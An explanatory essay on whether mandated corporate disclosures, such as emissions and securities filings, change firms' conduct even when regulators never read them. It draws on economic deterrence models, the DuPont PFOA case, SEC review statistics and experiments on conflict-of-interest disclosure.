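# Whether mandated disclosures discipline firms even when regulators never read them

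## What it means for an unread filing to discipline a firm

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty on a firm to state specified facts about itself to the public, its customers or a government agency. Listed companies publish accounts, factories report their emissions, and lenders print the cost of a loan. *The Use and Misuse of Disclosure as a Regulatory System* (Dalley, 2007) traces the method to England in 1360, when a ban on selling fish in secret replaced a fixed price. Lawmakers like it partly because requiring a report is easier than deciding which conduct to forbid. But the agencies that receive the reports often lack the staff to read them.

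Suppose a plant that coats metal parts gives off solvent vapour. Each year its manager must send the environmental agency a form stating how many tonnes escaped. The agency's computer issues a receipt and stores the form, but nobody there opens it. The form is an unread filing, which the receiving agency stores but does not examine when it arrives. Does the duty to send it reduce the plant's emissions?

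### Filing, reading, acting, changing

Arguments about disclosure often treat four separate events as one: a plant files a form, somebody reads it, the reader acts on it, and the plant changes what it does. Each of the first three can happen without the next. An official may read that the plant released 40 tonnes and do nothing, because that amount is legal or the official has no time. The agency may fine the plant, and the plant may pay and change nothing. A manager may also fix a leak even though nobody has read the form.

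Only the last event is discipline, which here means an improvement in the firm's conduct rather than a change in what it writes. Switching the plant to a water-based coating counts. Adopting an estimation formula that lowers the reported figure to 30 tonnes does not, because the plant's actual emissions stay the same. Sending the dirtiest job to a contractor across town also lowers the plant's figure, but probably just moves the vapour.

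Legal scholars and accounting researchers make similar distinctions. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, separates disclosures that help buyers choose among existing products from those that push sellers to improve their products. Accounting researchers use "real effects" to mean effects on a firm's operations, investment and financing rather than on its reporting. The European Accounting Association's *Real effects of disclosure regulation* (2017) points out that real effects are the main purpose of some recent rules, occasionally an explicit one.

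One view is that each of the four events depends on the one before it, so a filing cannot discipline a firm if nobody reads it. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) comes close to this view. It concludes from case analyses of eight transparency policies that such policies work only when the information enters the everyday routines of both the people who use it and the firms that disclose it. If that holds everywhere, a form with no users achieves nothing. Much of the dispute is about whether it does, since some disclosure policies have purposes other than informing the public.

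"Nobody reads it" can also mean several things. Perhaps no one will ever open the plant's form. It may go unread until a neighbour falls ill and an investigator pulls ten years of forms in an afternoon. Or the agency may ignore it while a local newspaper downloads it the week it appears. The manager who signs the form cannot know in advance which will happen.

### Four ways the form might still restrain the plant

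Later liability means penalties or damages that follow when an old filing proves false, incomplete or damning. Suppose a firm emitted 40 tonnes but reported 4. If a neighbour sues, the signed and dated form is evidence of the false report. If the firm had reported 40, the form would be evidence that the owner knew. Either way, the manager has a reason to cut the emissions and not just the reported figure. Dalley cites the view that the drafters of the American securities laws counted on such lawsuits, and wanted executives' pay disclosed partly to give shareholders evidence for suits over waste. Delay weakens the incentive, because a manager who expects to have moved on in three years may not care about a trial in ten.

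An agency may also open the file only after something else brings it to the plant. If an employee phones in a tip, for example, the old forms can help the inspector show how long the problem has lasted. The penalty can then be for the vapour itself, with the form as supporting evidence. Financial fraud cases often start this way. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002) reports that, according to staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tips from insiders, odd results and news stories set off many inquiries, while referrals from the officials who review filings accounted for a small portion.

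Outside readers are people outside the firm and the agency who read a filing, such as journalists, analysts, researchers, campaign groups and claimants' lawyers. They can embarrass the firm, sue it, or tell its customers what they found. Dalley notes that analysts and journalists working from public filings were the first to uncover the irregularities at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. But many people had the filings, and according to the Senate staff, all 15 analysts at major Wall Street firms who covered Enron were still recommending its shares when the news broke. Dalley does not take the episode as proof that disclosure prevents fraud.

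The internal effect is the change in a firm's conduct that comes from preparing, checking and signing a filing. Somebody at the plant has to measure the solvent to fill in the form, perhaps for the first time, and may find that a worn seal is wasting expensive material. A director who has to sign may ask why the figure is so high. In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) reviewed the psychology of disclosure rules and found that such rules often change the discloser's behaviour more than the audience's. They call this the "telltale heart effect", after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer's own guilt gives him away. For example, the American rule that employers must tell workers about hazardous chemicals seems to affect employers' decisions more than workers'. In most of their cases, though, the discloser could expect some reader, so the effect may depend on an audience,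 even an imagined one. Disclosure can also make conduct worse, since an adviser who has declared a conflict of interest may feel licensed to exploit it.

### Customers, the public and the agency alone

How much these routes matter depends on who can see the disclosure, and so does the evidence.

If the plant sold paint and had to print the solvent content on the tin, it would be disclosing to consumers. The disclosure would work mainly through shoppers who read the label, understood it and bought a different tin, or through a maker who reformulated the paint before they could. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that disclosure fails, relying largely on settings like this one, where the readers are consumers, borrowers or patients. Craswell accepts much of their work but finds the claim that disclosure almost never works "far too broad".

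A public filing is a mandated report that anyone may obtain and read. It does not need many readers to discipline a firm. Few investors have the time or training to use a company's annual report, as Dalley observes. The system relies on professionals who do, and their trading moves the share price. For the plant, one persistent reporter might be enough. So a finding that ordinary people skip the small print is weak evidence about public filings.

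A confidential filing can be read only by the agency that receives it and those the agency may share it with. The European Accounting Association's list of rules with real effects includes one such filing, the country-by-country reports of key financial figures that multinational companies give tax authorities. Some of the new disclosure laws for AI developers also use confidential filings. If the plant's form were confidential, the newspaper and the campaign group couldn't read it, and a claimant's lawyer might never learn what was in it. That would leave the agency's power to go back to its own files, and any effect that preparing the form has inside the plant. The success of public registers therefore can't be assumed to carry over to confidential filings.

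### Why agencies leave filings unread

Regulators leave filings unread mainly because they lack staff. The shortage affects some filings more than others, and the SEC's history shows which ones.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public must first file a registration statement, a long description of itself and the offer. Congress planned for officials to do little reading. A statement would take effect automatically after 20 days unless the agency opened formal proceedings, and a later SEC chairman wrote that the drafters expected an ordinary one to "lie in the Commission's files for 20 days without amendment". Platt (2024), in *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure*, uses archives and oral histories to show that officials never ran the law that way. When the registration duty began in July 1933, companies quickly filed many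 statements, more than 100 by some accounts. The Federal Trade Commission, which administered the law until Congress created the SEC a year later, had about a dozen people to handle them. Their director, Baldwin Bane, had them read every statement. The staff judged all the statements materially deficient and wanted formal proceedings against every company. Bane instead sent letters listing the faults and inviting corrections, and told companies to file a trivial "delaying amendment" that restarted the 20-day clock. After that, hardly any sale went ahead until staff had reviewed the statement and the company had answered them.

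Platt reads this as a response to scarcity. The letters got the companies' own lawyers and accountants to help with corrections that the agency could not have made alone.

The same reviewers soon took on annual reports too. But an annual report describes a year that is over, and no transaction has to wait for its review. When first-time share offerings surged in the late 1990s, staff gave them priority and reviewed fewer annual reports. The Senate staff counted full or financial-statement reviews of only 2,280 of the 14,600 annual reports filed in fiscal year 2001, about 16%. About 53% of public companies had gone three years without such a review. The SEC had reviewed none of Enron's annual reports after 1997.

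The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to review each reporting company at least once every three years. In scheduling reviews, the SEC must consider certain warning signs, such as restated results or a volatile share price. It can therefore comply with the law while leaving two out of three of a company's annual reports unexamined.

In practice the staff do more than the minimum. The SEC Office of Inspector General counted 6,695 annual-report reviews over fiscal years 2023 and 2024 in *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025). Just under 300 employees were responsible for more than 7,400 companies. If each company filed one report a year, the staff reviewed around 45% of the reports. Most reviews covered only the financial statements and related disclosures, and two of the nine industry offices completed no full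 review in the two years. Companies cannot easily predict when they will be reviewed, because the SEC keeps its further selection criteria secret.

The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) warns that even a review does not guarantee that a disclosure is complete and accurate. One official described the work to the Senate staff as a "desk audit", and a company that lied about its revenue might well pass. An official at the environmental agency who read the plant's form would likewise notice a blank box but not a faulty meter.

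The government shutdown of autumn 2025 brought back the 1933 design for a few weeks. SEC staff could not review registration statements, but Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm, told clients that the SEC had pointed to a way around this. If a company left out the usual delaying language, its statement would take effect on the twentieth day after filing. Companies filed over 900 registration statements during the shutdown, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance Following Government Shutdown* (2025). To clear the backlog, the SEC then paused its annual-report reviews. By March 2026 it had restarted them but planned fewer than in earlier years, according to Dunshee's *Corp Fin’s Disclosure Review Program* (2026), which reports on a conference where SEC staff spoke. Officials first read the filings that cannot proceed without them, so they would read the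 plant's form last because it holds nothing up.

### How researchers can tell whether a filing changed anything

If the plant's emissions fall after the duty begins, the cause may instead be a higher solvent price or fewer orders. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the duty, and good estimates have been scarce. Leuz and Wysocki (2015) surveyed the field in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* and found that evidence on causal effects was "relatively rare" and evidence on real effects was lacking.

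A difference-in-differences study compares the change among affected firms with the change among unaffected ones. Suppose one state introduces the form and its neighbour does not. Average emissions per plant fall from 50 tonnes to 40 in the first state, and from 46 to 43 in the second. The estimated effect is (40 − 50) − (43 − 46), a fall of 7 tonnes. This estimate is right only if emissions in the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier years.

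Regression discontinuity compares plants just above and just below a cut-off. If only plants with ten or more workers must file, those with nine and those with ten should otherwise be similar, so a sharp difference in their emissions suggests that the duty to file caused it. The method breaks down if managers stop hiring at nine to avoid filing, which is why researchers check for an unusually large number of plants just below the cut-off. The result also applies only to plants near that size, so it is little guide to much larger ones, such as refineries.

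Both designs are natural experiments, in which researchers use a rule change or threshold that they did not set. In a randomised field experiment, researchers work with an agency to choose at random which real plants must file, or which receive a warning letter or an audit. Random selection makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Such trials are expensive and need a willing agency, and a manager who knows about the trial may behave unusually well while it lasts.

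Unread filings add two difficulties for researchers. First, the filed figure is a poor measure of success, because a firm can improve it by writing differently, and plants with no duty to file provide no figure for comparison. Data the firm does not write, such as air monitor readings, work better. Second, researchers cannot tell from a fall of 7 tonnes alone whether the cause was the newspaper, the fear of a lawsuit or the worn seal. To separate these causes, they look for settings where one is ruled out, as confidentiality rules out pressure from outside readers, or they ask the people who fill in the forms.

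## Economic models: when an unread filing should deter

Suppose the plant that coats metal parts could save money by letting its solvent vapour escape and reporting a low figure. In the standard economic account, its owners compare the saving with the penalty they expect. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed law enforcement this way. He treated the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and the size of the punishment, as things that governments can adjust. In its simplest form, a firm that cares only about average outcomes breaks the rule and hides it when

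G > p × S

Here G is the gain from the misconduct, p is the chance that it comes to light and brings a penalty, and S is the size of that penalty, including lost business. The misconduct breaks even when p equals G divided by S. The condition doesn't depend on who exposes the firm, so a form that the agency never opens can still deter the plant if somebody else makes p large enough.

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) applied the condition to DuPont, an American company that used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. In 1984 its executives learned that the chemical had reached nearby drinking water. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in 1984 money over the remaining years of production. DuPont eventually paid legal penalties worth about $100 million in 1984 money. Leaving reputation aside,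 it was therefore more profitable not to build the incinerator as long as executives put the chance of exposure below 19%. Giving up PFOA altogether would have cost about $1.1 billion in profits, so it would not have been worthwhile even if exposure had been certain.

The executives doubled production without installing the incinerator. Shapira and Zingales cannot tell how likely the executives thought exposure was. But insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so the executives probably thought a penalty would be large but was unlikely.

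### When it pays to confess

Becker's condition leaves out the possibility that a firm reports itself. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added it. Let R be the penalty for a firm that admits a violation. A firm that keeps quiet expects to pay p × S, so confession pays when

R ≤ p × S

An agency that sets R equal to p × S, or slightly below it, can get violators to confess with almost no loss of deterrence, because they expect to pay about the same whether or not they report. Kaplow and Shavell point to two benefits. The agency saves the cost of detecting firms that have already reported, and those firms face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

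The scheme needs some chance of detection, whatever the source. If p is zero, a firm will not accept any positive R. Changing R can also make a large difference. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies a limited amnesty for reporting risks late. According to Shapira and Zingales, companies submitted 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. The ordinary threat of detection had evidently been too weak to prompt these reports, although the count doesn't show how many of them mattered.

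Kaplow and Shavell assume that an official receives the confession and collects R. If nobody reads the filing, nobody collects R, so the plant could truthfully report 40 tonnes, pay nothing, and carry on. The report would hurt the plant only if it later turned up in a lawsuit. A register can therefore be full of accurate figures without disciplining firms.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The plant gains 10 by hiding its emissions and exposure costs it 50, so the break-even chance of exposure is 20%. The agency has a 2% chance of exposing the plant, outside readers have a 10% chance, and a court has a 15% chance after somebody falls ill. If these chances are independent, the plant's chance of escaping all three is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of exposure.

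| Who might expose the plant | Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | Does hiding pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency 2%, outside readers 10%, court 15% | 25.0% | 12.5 | No |
| Outside readers 10%, court 15% | 23.5% | 11.75 | No |
| Agency 2%, court 15% | 16.7% | 8.35 | Yes |
| Agency 2%, court 5% | 6.9% | 3.45 | Yes |

Removing the agency's small chance barely matters, but a confidential filing removes the outside readers, which is enough to make hiding profitable. In the last row, the court's chance also falls, on the assumption that some lawsuits start with a tip from an outside reader.

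But the last row is hard to reconcile with the first. If lawsuits start with readers' tips, the readers' 10% and the court's 15% partly count the same cases twice. Suppose a court exposes the plant whenever a reader does, and otherwise has a 5% chance of exposing it. The court's total chance is then 14.5%, close to the original figure, but the overall chance of exposure is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95), or about 16%. The expected penalty is 8.1, so hiding would be profitable even with a public filing.

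Given the original three chances, the overall chance of being caught could be anywhere from 15% to 27%. It is 15% if a court would also catch everything that the agency and readers catch, and 27% if no two of them would catch the same case. The break-even chance of 20% falls inside that range, so knowing how often each route works is not enough to say whether the plant will comply.

In DuPont's case the overlap was large. Shapira and Zingales found that both periods of intense press coverage followed the release of company documents through litigation, so the press added to the damage but was hardly a separate chance of discovery. Assuming independence can also understate the chance of exposure when several events must coincide. Shapira and Zingales argue that four unlikely events had to coincide before DuPont paid what it did. To illustrate, they give each a 50% chance and multiply, which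 yields about 6%. But the same lawyer took the case, found the documents and helped turn a settlement into a large health study, so the events were probably linked and their joint chance higher than this multiplication suggests.

Active outside readers may also make an agency lazier. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models a game between AI developers, users, regulators and commentators. In one version, commentators can pay to find out whether a developer's product is safe, and users can follow their advice. When both do so, a regulator gains nothing by paying for proper checks, because users already avoid the unsafe product. For the plant, losing the agency would matter little while the local newspaper kept reading, but if the newspaper then closed, only the court's 15% would remain.

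### What a signed form adds to the sum

If the plant had no duty to file, it could pollute secretly. The duty changes its incentives because hiding the pollution then usually requires a false statement, which can itself be an offence.

That offence is often easier to prove than the harm. A lawyer may need years of medical evidence to show that the vapour made a neighbour ill, but only two documents to show that the manager wrote 4 tonnes when the plant's own meter recorded 40. Proving that the manager knew can still be difficult. Suppose a false figure adds 15 to the penalty. With no outside readers, the expected penalty rises from 8.35 to 10.9 (16.7% of 65), and hiding is no longer profitable. In the last row of the table, it rises only to 4.5. The total penalty there would have to reach about 145 to deter the plant, which may be more than the plant is worth.

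A dated record also prevents a firm from pleading ignorance, and DuPont's conduct suggests how much a firm may value that defense. One of its in-house lawyers held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. Recipients of a 1994 memo on the chemical's effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, calls spending of this general kind "investing in uninspectability" and argues that a firm can influence its chance of being caught. Higher penalties may then backfire by giving companies more reason to suppress information, as Shapira and Zingales warn.

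A firm that must state a figure every year finds it harder to avoid leaving a record. If the form raised the chance of exposure in court from 15% to 20%, the total chance of exposure without outside readers would be 21.6% and the expected penalty would be 10.8, again just enough to deter.

Whether an unread filing deters depends heavily on what the firm has to state. Under the American law on toxic substances, companies had to report evidence that a chemical posed a "substantial risk", and a company could persuade itself that its evidence fell short. DuPont also reported PFOA under several names. When its tests showed exposure far above its own guideline of one part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. A firm that must report a tonnage has less room for such manoeuvres, though it still has some, as the earlier example of the estimation formula showed.

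The separate penalty also has to be large enough for the firm to notice. DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claim that it had failed to disclose information. That was a small part of the more than $1.1 billion it had paid over PFOA by 2017.

### Delay and departing managers

Those payments arrived mostly in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discounted them at 9.8% a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984, which reduced $1.1 billion to about $100 million. A single payment of $1 billion in 2017 would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984, and the break-even chance of exposure would have been above 40%. Even a five-year wait, at a discount rate of 5%, reduces the plant's expected penalty from 12.5 to 9.8, just below its gain. Courts can offset the effect of delay by charging interest from the date of the harm.

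Charging interest on a delayed penalty does not solve the problem of managers who leave before the firm pays it. Of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when serious press coverage began. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage linking the other ten to the affair. Most of the 1984 board belonged to an incentive plan tied to the company's earnings, so they stood to share in the gain from their decision, while later shareholders bore most of the penalty.

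### When disclosure duties make information worse

A duty to disclose can discourage a firm from learning what it would have to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that choose how much to learn about their products' dangers, and found that firms learn more when they may withhold bad results than when they must publish whatever they find. The difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. DuPont's executives were similarly reluctant in 1991, when they refused to fund a study of PFOA exposure and decided to "do the study after we are sued". A duty to measure something each year avoids part of the problem, since the firm cannot comply by staying ignorant.

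Heavy penalties can produce too many reports instead of too few. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, studied the reports that banks send to the authorities about suspicious transactions. A bank can face a fine for failing to report a transfer that later turns out to be money laundering. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent one. In the model, the bank examines a transfer and sees either a worrying sign or a reassuring one, and neither is fully reliable. Even after a reassuring sign, the bank will file a report when

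q × I × F > c

where q is the remaining chance that the transfer is laundering, I is the chance that investigators would uncover laundering without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. Take some invented values: q is 1%, I is 20% and a report costs $100. Once the fine passes $50,000, the bank reports everything. Investigators then learn nothing from receiving a report, because every transfer has one. As the fine increases, prosecutions in the model first rise and then fall back to where they would be if the banks reported nothing. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that a bank has some reason to leave the innocent ones out.

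American data from the period fit this account. Banks filed more and more reports between 1996 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But two national trends over a few years could have many other causes, and a closer test is evidence against the account. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used a difference-in-differences analysis and found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, including more high-quality ones. This does not refute Takáts, since an inspection may put much less pressure on a bank than a very large fine, but it shows that more pressure need not mean worse reports. *Type I, Type II Errors and Deterrence in Anti-Money Laundering* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), also on Italy, found a trade-off between accuracy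 and deterrence.

Banks report on their customers, while the plant reports on itself, so the model does not apply directly. The nearest equivalent is padding. A firm that fears liability for omissions may mention every conceivable risk, which makes the important sentence hard to find. Takáts suspects something like this in company reporting, and cites figures showing that the average annual report of a large American company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. If padding cut the outside readers' chance from 10% to 3%, the plant's expected penalty would fall from 12.5 to 9.6, and it could again profit from polluting.

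### Learning that nobody reads

The p in Becker's condition is the manager's belief about the chance of exposure, and experience can change it. Suppose a manager initially believes that the form has a one-in-ten chance each year of drawing a question, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it came from ten years of filing. After ten years without a question, the estimate falls to one in twenty. *After FinCEN leak, banks want more help from regulators*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports a similar experience among bank compliance officers, who complain that suspicious activity reports go into a "black hole", with little feedback from the authorities.

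A firm that hears nothing after filing can't be sure its report went unread, because investigators may use a report without telling the bank that filed it. A few quiet years may convince a plant manager that the agency and the newspaper aren't looking, but they are little evidence about the courts, where a lawsuit over this year's form might begin ten years from now. One well-publicised case, especially one involving a similar plant, could also make the manager expect scrutiny again after years of silence.

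### Three predictions

The models lead to three predictions that researchers can test.

1. Public filings should improve firms' conduct even when the agency does not read them, provided that outside readers are active. The improvement should be smaller where there is no newspaper or campaign group to look at the forms, and it should shrink if an existing one closes.

2. Confidential filings should improve conduct only as far as firms expect the agency, or somebody it shares them with, to use them. Tax filings offer a test, because tax authorities have an obvious use for what they receive and the public cannot see it.

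3. The improvement should fade as firms learn that nobody uses the filings, and recover after a visible penalty or lawsuit. If it lasts for many years without either, the likelier explanation is the internal effect, which does not depend on the chance of exposure.

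## Readership and laboratory studies: the case that mandated disclosure fails

The economic models assume that anyone who opens a disclosure can understand it and act on it. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider think ordinary people seldom do either. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred duties to disclose, and reviewed other researchers' studies of how such duties had worked. They published an article in 2011 and later expanded it into a book. Summarising the book in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

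Critics of mandated disclosure argue that people do not read disclosures, do not understand the ones they read and make poor use of the ones they understand, while lawmakers keep adding more because a new mandate seems to cost nothing. These critics doubt that any redesign can help, because a disclosure succeeds only if lawmakers, firms and readers each get many difficult steps right. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

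### Few people open the document

The best count of readers comes from software licences. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

An earlier version of the study, by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), covered 66 companies and describes the method in detail. The data came from American households that let a research firm record every web page they visited and how long they stayed. The researchers could not see who intended to buy, so they tried several definitions of a shopper, from anyone who viewed two pages to people who had started to pay, and the result hardly changed. They counted anyone who spent more than a second on the licence page as a reader,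 so the true share of readers is probably even lower.

The number of readers matters because many economists had argued that a few careful ones are enough to discipline a seller. A seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers must offer everybody decent terms or lose the readers' business. In one well-known numerical example, a third of buyers had to be informed for this to work. Bakos and colleagues estimated that offering one generous term, maintenance and support, would cost a software company more than losing every customer who reads the terms. This would probably be true even with ten times as many readers. Readers therefore do not discipline sellers in this market, though Bakos and colleagues point out that sellers' concern for their reputation still might.

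Companies write these licences to protect themselves, so they are not really mandated disclosures. A contributor to The Regulatory Review, an online publication about regulation, made the same complaint about the book's use of the enormous iTunes terms as an example. But people skip mandated disclosures too. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, a review of the book, repeats its count of 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing, along with the admission by Richard Posner, a prominent American judge, about his own home loan: "I didn't read, I just signed".

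A public filing could still work at that readership rate, because one reporter among the few readers may be enough.

### Understanding and using what the document says

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 required American lenders to state the cost of a loan in a standard way. According to a 1971 study cited by Bakos and colleagues, the share of families who could accurately estimate their own interest rate rose from 14% before the law to 21% after it. The share rose by half, but 79% of families still could not. The study tested people on loans they already had, so it does not show whether anyone used the figure to compare lenders.

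Craswell agrees with "roughly 85%" of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but objects that their article never states how much improvement would count as success. Every disclosure fails if the bar is high enough. Their book does set a standard, which Bubb describes as understanding a choice well enough to analyse it and decide carefully, but that is a lot to expect of someone making a small purchase such as a toaster.

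Many people do not want to make such decisions at all. In studies the book cites, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment, and employees typically spent less than an hour choosing their retirement investments. The book argues that skipping most disclosures is sensible, so better drafting would not make people read them.

Even people who understand a warning may be unable to use it. In an experiment from Cain's doctoral thesis, 112 students estimated quantities such as the American population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction. The suggestions swayed the students strongly, and the warnings made no significant difference.

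A warning can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports experiments in which people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes, one worth on average more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers would get a prize only if the chooser took the worse roll. Among choosers whom these advisers told to take the worse roll, 52% did so when they did not know about the adviser's interest, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. After the disclosure they trusted the advice less, but they felt awkward about refusing it because that would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could choose in private or when the information came from somebody else. A patient facing a doctor may well feel this pressure, but a lawyer reading an old emissions form would not.

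### Why the mandates multiply

The claim about lawmakers rests on history and counting, not experiments. Congress simplified the Truth in Lending rules in 1980 after complaints that borrowers could not follow them, but lawmakers heard much the same complaints after the 2008 financial crisis. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that simplification never lasts. Each new scandal prompts calls for firms to disclose one more fact, and hardly anyone objects because an extra disclosure looks harmless. But each one takes some attention away from the others, which Bubb calls "overgrazing on the disclosure commons". He finds the account persuasive, but lawmakers' tendency to add disclosures doesn't prove that each one is useless.

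### Advisers who disclosed and then exaggerated more

The evidence so far concerns the reader. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) examines how disclosure affects the person who makes it, which is closer to the question of whether disclosure disciplines firms.

They had 147 students play one of two roles. Advisers examined jars of coins closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the suggestion, glimpsed the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but the others earned more when the guess was too high, and only some of these had to have that fact printed under their advice. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's thesis gives the averages for each group:

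| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

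Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for it. Their average guess under disclosure happened to be within two cents of the true average, but individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error grew. Estimators also earned less, though the drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

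Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel that biased advice is acceptable once the listener has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Or advisers may exaggerate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. But Cain and colleagues also say they do not believe disclosure always benefits advisers and hurts the people they advise, in a passage from the 2005 paper that Decision Science News reproduces in *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*

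Disclosure's effect on advisers has held up well. Cain's thesis also reports a study of 261 people in which estimators guessed the sale prices of Pittsburgh houses. Advisers with an incentive to exaggerate suggested $236,137 on average when they hid the incentive and $255,394 when they disclosed it, while advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,000. The study became part of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore 2011). FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one repeat of that work, from 2019, as successful. The replication again found more biased advice under disclosure, but little or no sign that disclosure made estimators less accurate. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore better than the evidence that it hurts the people advised.

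Much of this work comes from a small group of researchers who often write together. Deck and Tracy, who are outside that group, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, they also report that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

### What turns the result around

In all of these experiments, advisers could not remove their conflict of interest. A firm usually has more choice. The plant's manager can switch to a water-based coating and have less to report.

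Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can avoid a conflict of interest. They first replicated the original result with a new task, in which advisers told a partner how many dots in a large grid were filled in. Disclosure raised the average overstatement from 29 dots to 92. New advisers then chose between a payment that rewarded accuracy and a larger, riskier one that rewarded exaggeration. Without disclosure, 63% chose the payment for exaggeration. When they would have to disclose their choice, 33% did, and the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8. In a further experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, disclosure reduced the share choosing that payment from 39% to 16%. Most of those who turned it down gave ethical reasons, and in the first of these two experiments they earned less on average than those who accepted it.

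This is the laboratory result that bears most closely on firms, and it favours disclosure. But every adviser in the disclosure groups knew that a particular person was about to read the statement. Sah and Loewenstein had no group whose disclosures went unread, so their results cannot show whether an unread filing would have the same effect.

In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) paired advisers with investors who could refuse to invest. Disclosure alone did not reduce the advisers' bias enough to solve the problem, but it reduced the bias markedly when investors could also pay to punish an adviser for bad advice. Such punishment resembles later liability, when an old filing gives somebody grounds to sue.

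Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that encouraging results such as Church and Kuang's come from artificial conditions. Church and Kuang's advisers knew the range in which the true value lay, so any advice outside it was a lie, and the penalty followed automatically once an investor asked for it. Real advisers can usually say they believed their advice, and often they did. Cain and Banker raise a related objection to Sah (2019). *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* found that disclosure reduces bias where people think the client should come first and increases it where they expect self-interest. Cain and Banker say that in some of Sah's designs, the medical advisers were also the ones who could not plausibly deny giving bad advice.

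Their objection is weak against a filing that states a tonnage, because an investigator can check the figure against the plant's meter. It is stronger when the manager must judge whether the emissions are a serious risk, because the manager has about as much freedom to slant that judgment as Cain's advisers had when estimating the value of their coin jars.

### Shoppers, sellers and regulators

Most studies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider rely on test whether a disclosure helped somebody choose. In Craswell's terms, that test suits static disclosures but not dynamic ones, which are meant to make sellers improve their products. If a paint maker reformulated its paint before a solvent label came into force, a survey of shoppers might find that nobody had read the label or learned anything. The label would fail the static test even though the paint had improved. Craswell's examples of possible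 dynamic effects include restaurant hygiene grades and fuel-economy ratings for cars. He complains that Ben-Shahar and Schneider acknowledge some moderate successes, particularly for rating systems, and then move on.

His distinction does not show that every unread disclosure works. The theory that a few careful buyers keep sellers honest is also about improving products, but Bakos and colleagues found far too few such buyers. Sellers need some other reason to improve their products, such as the risk that somebody will publicise what they disclose.

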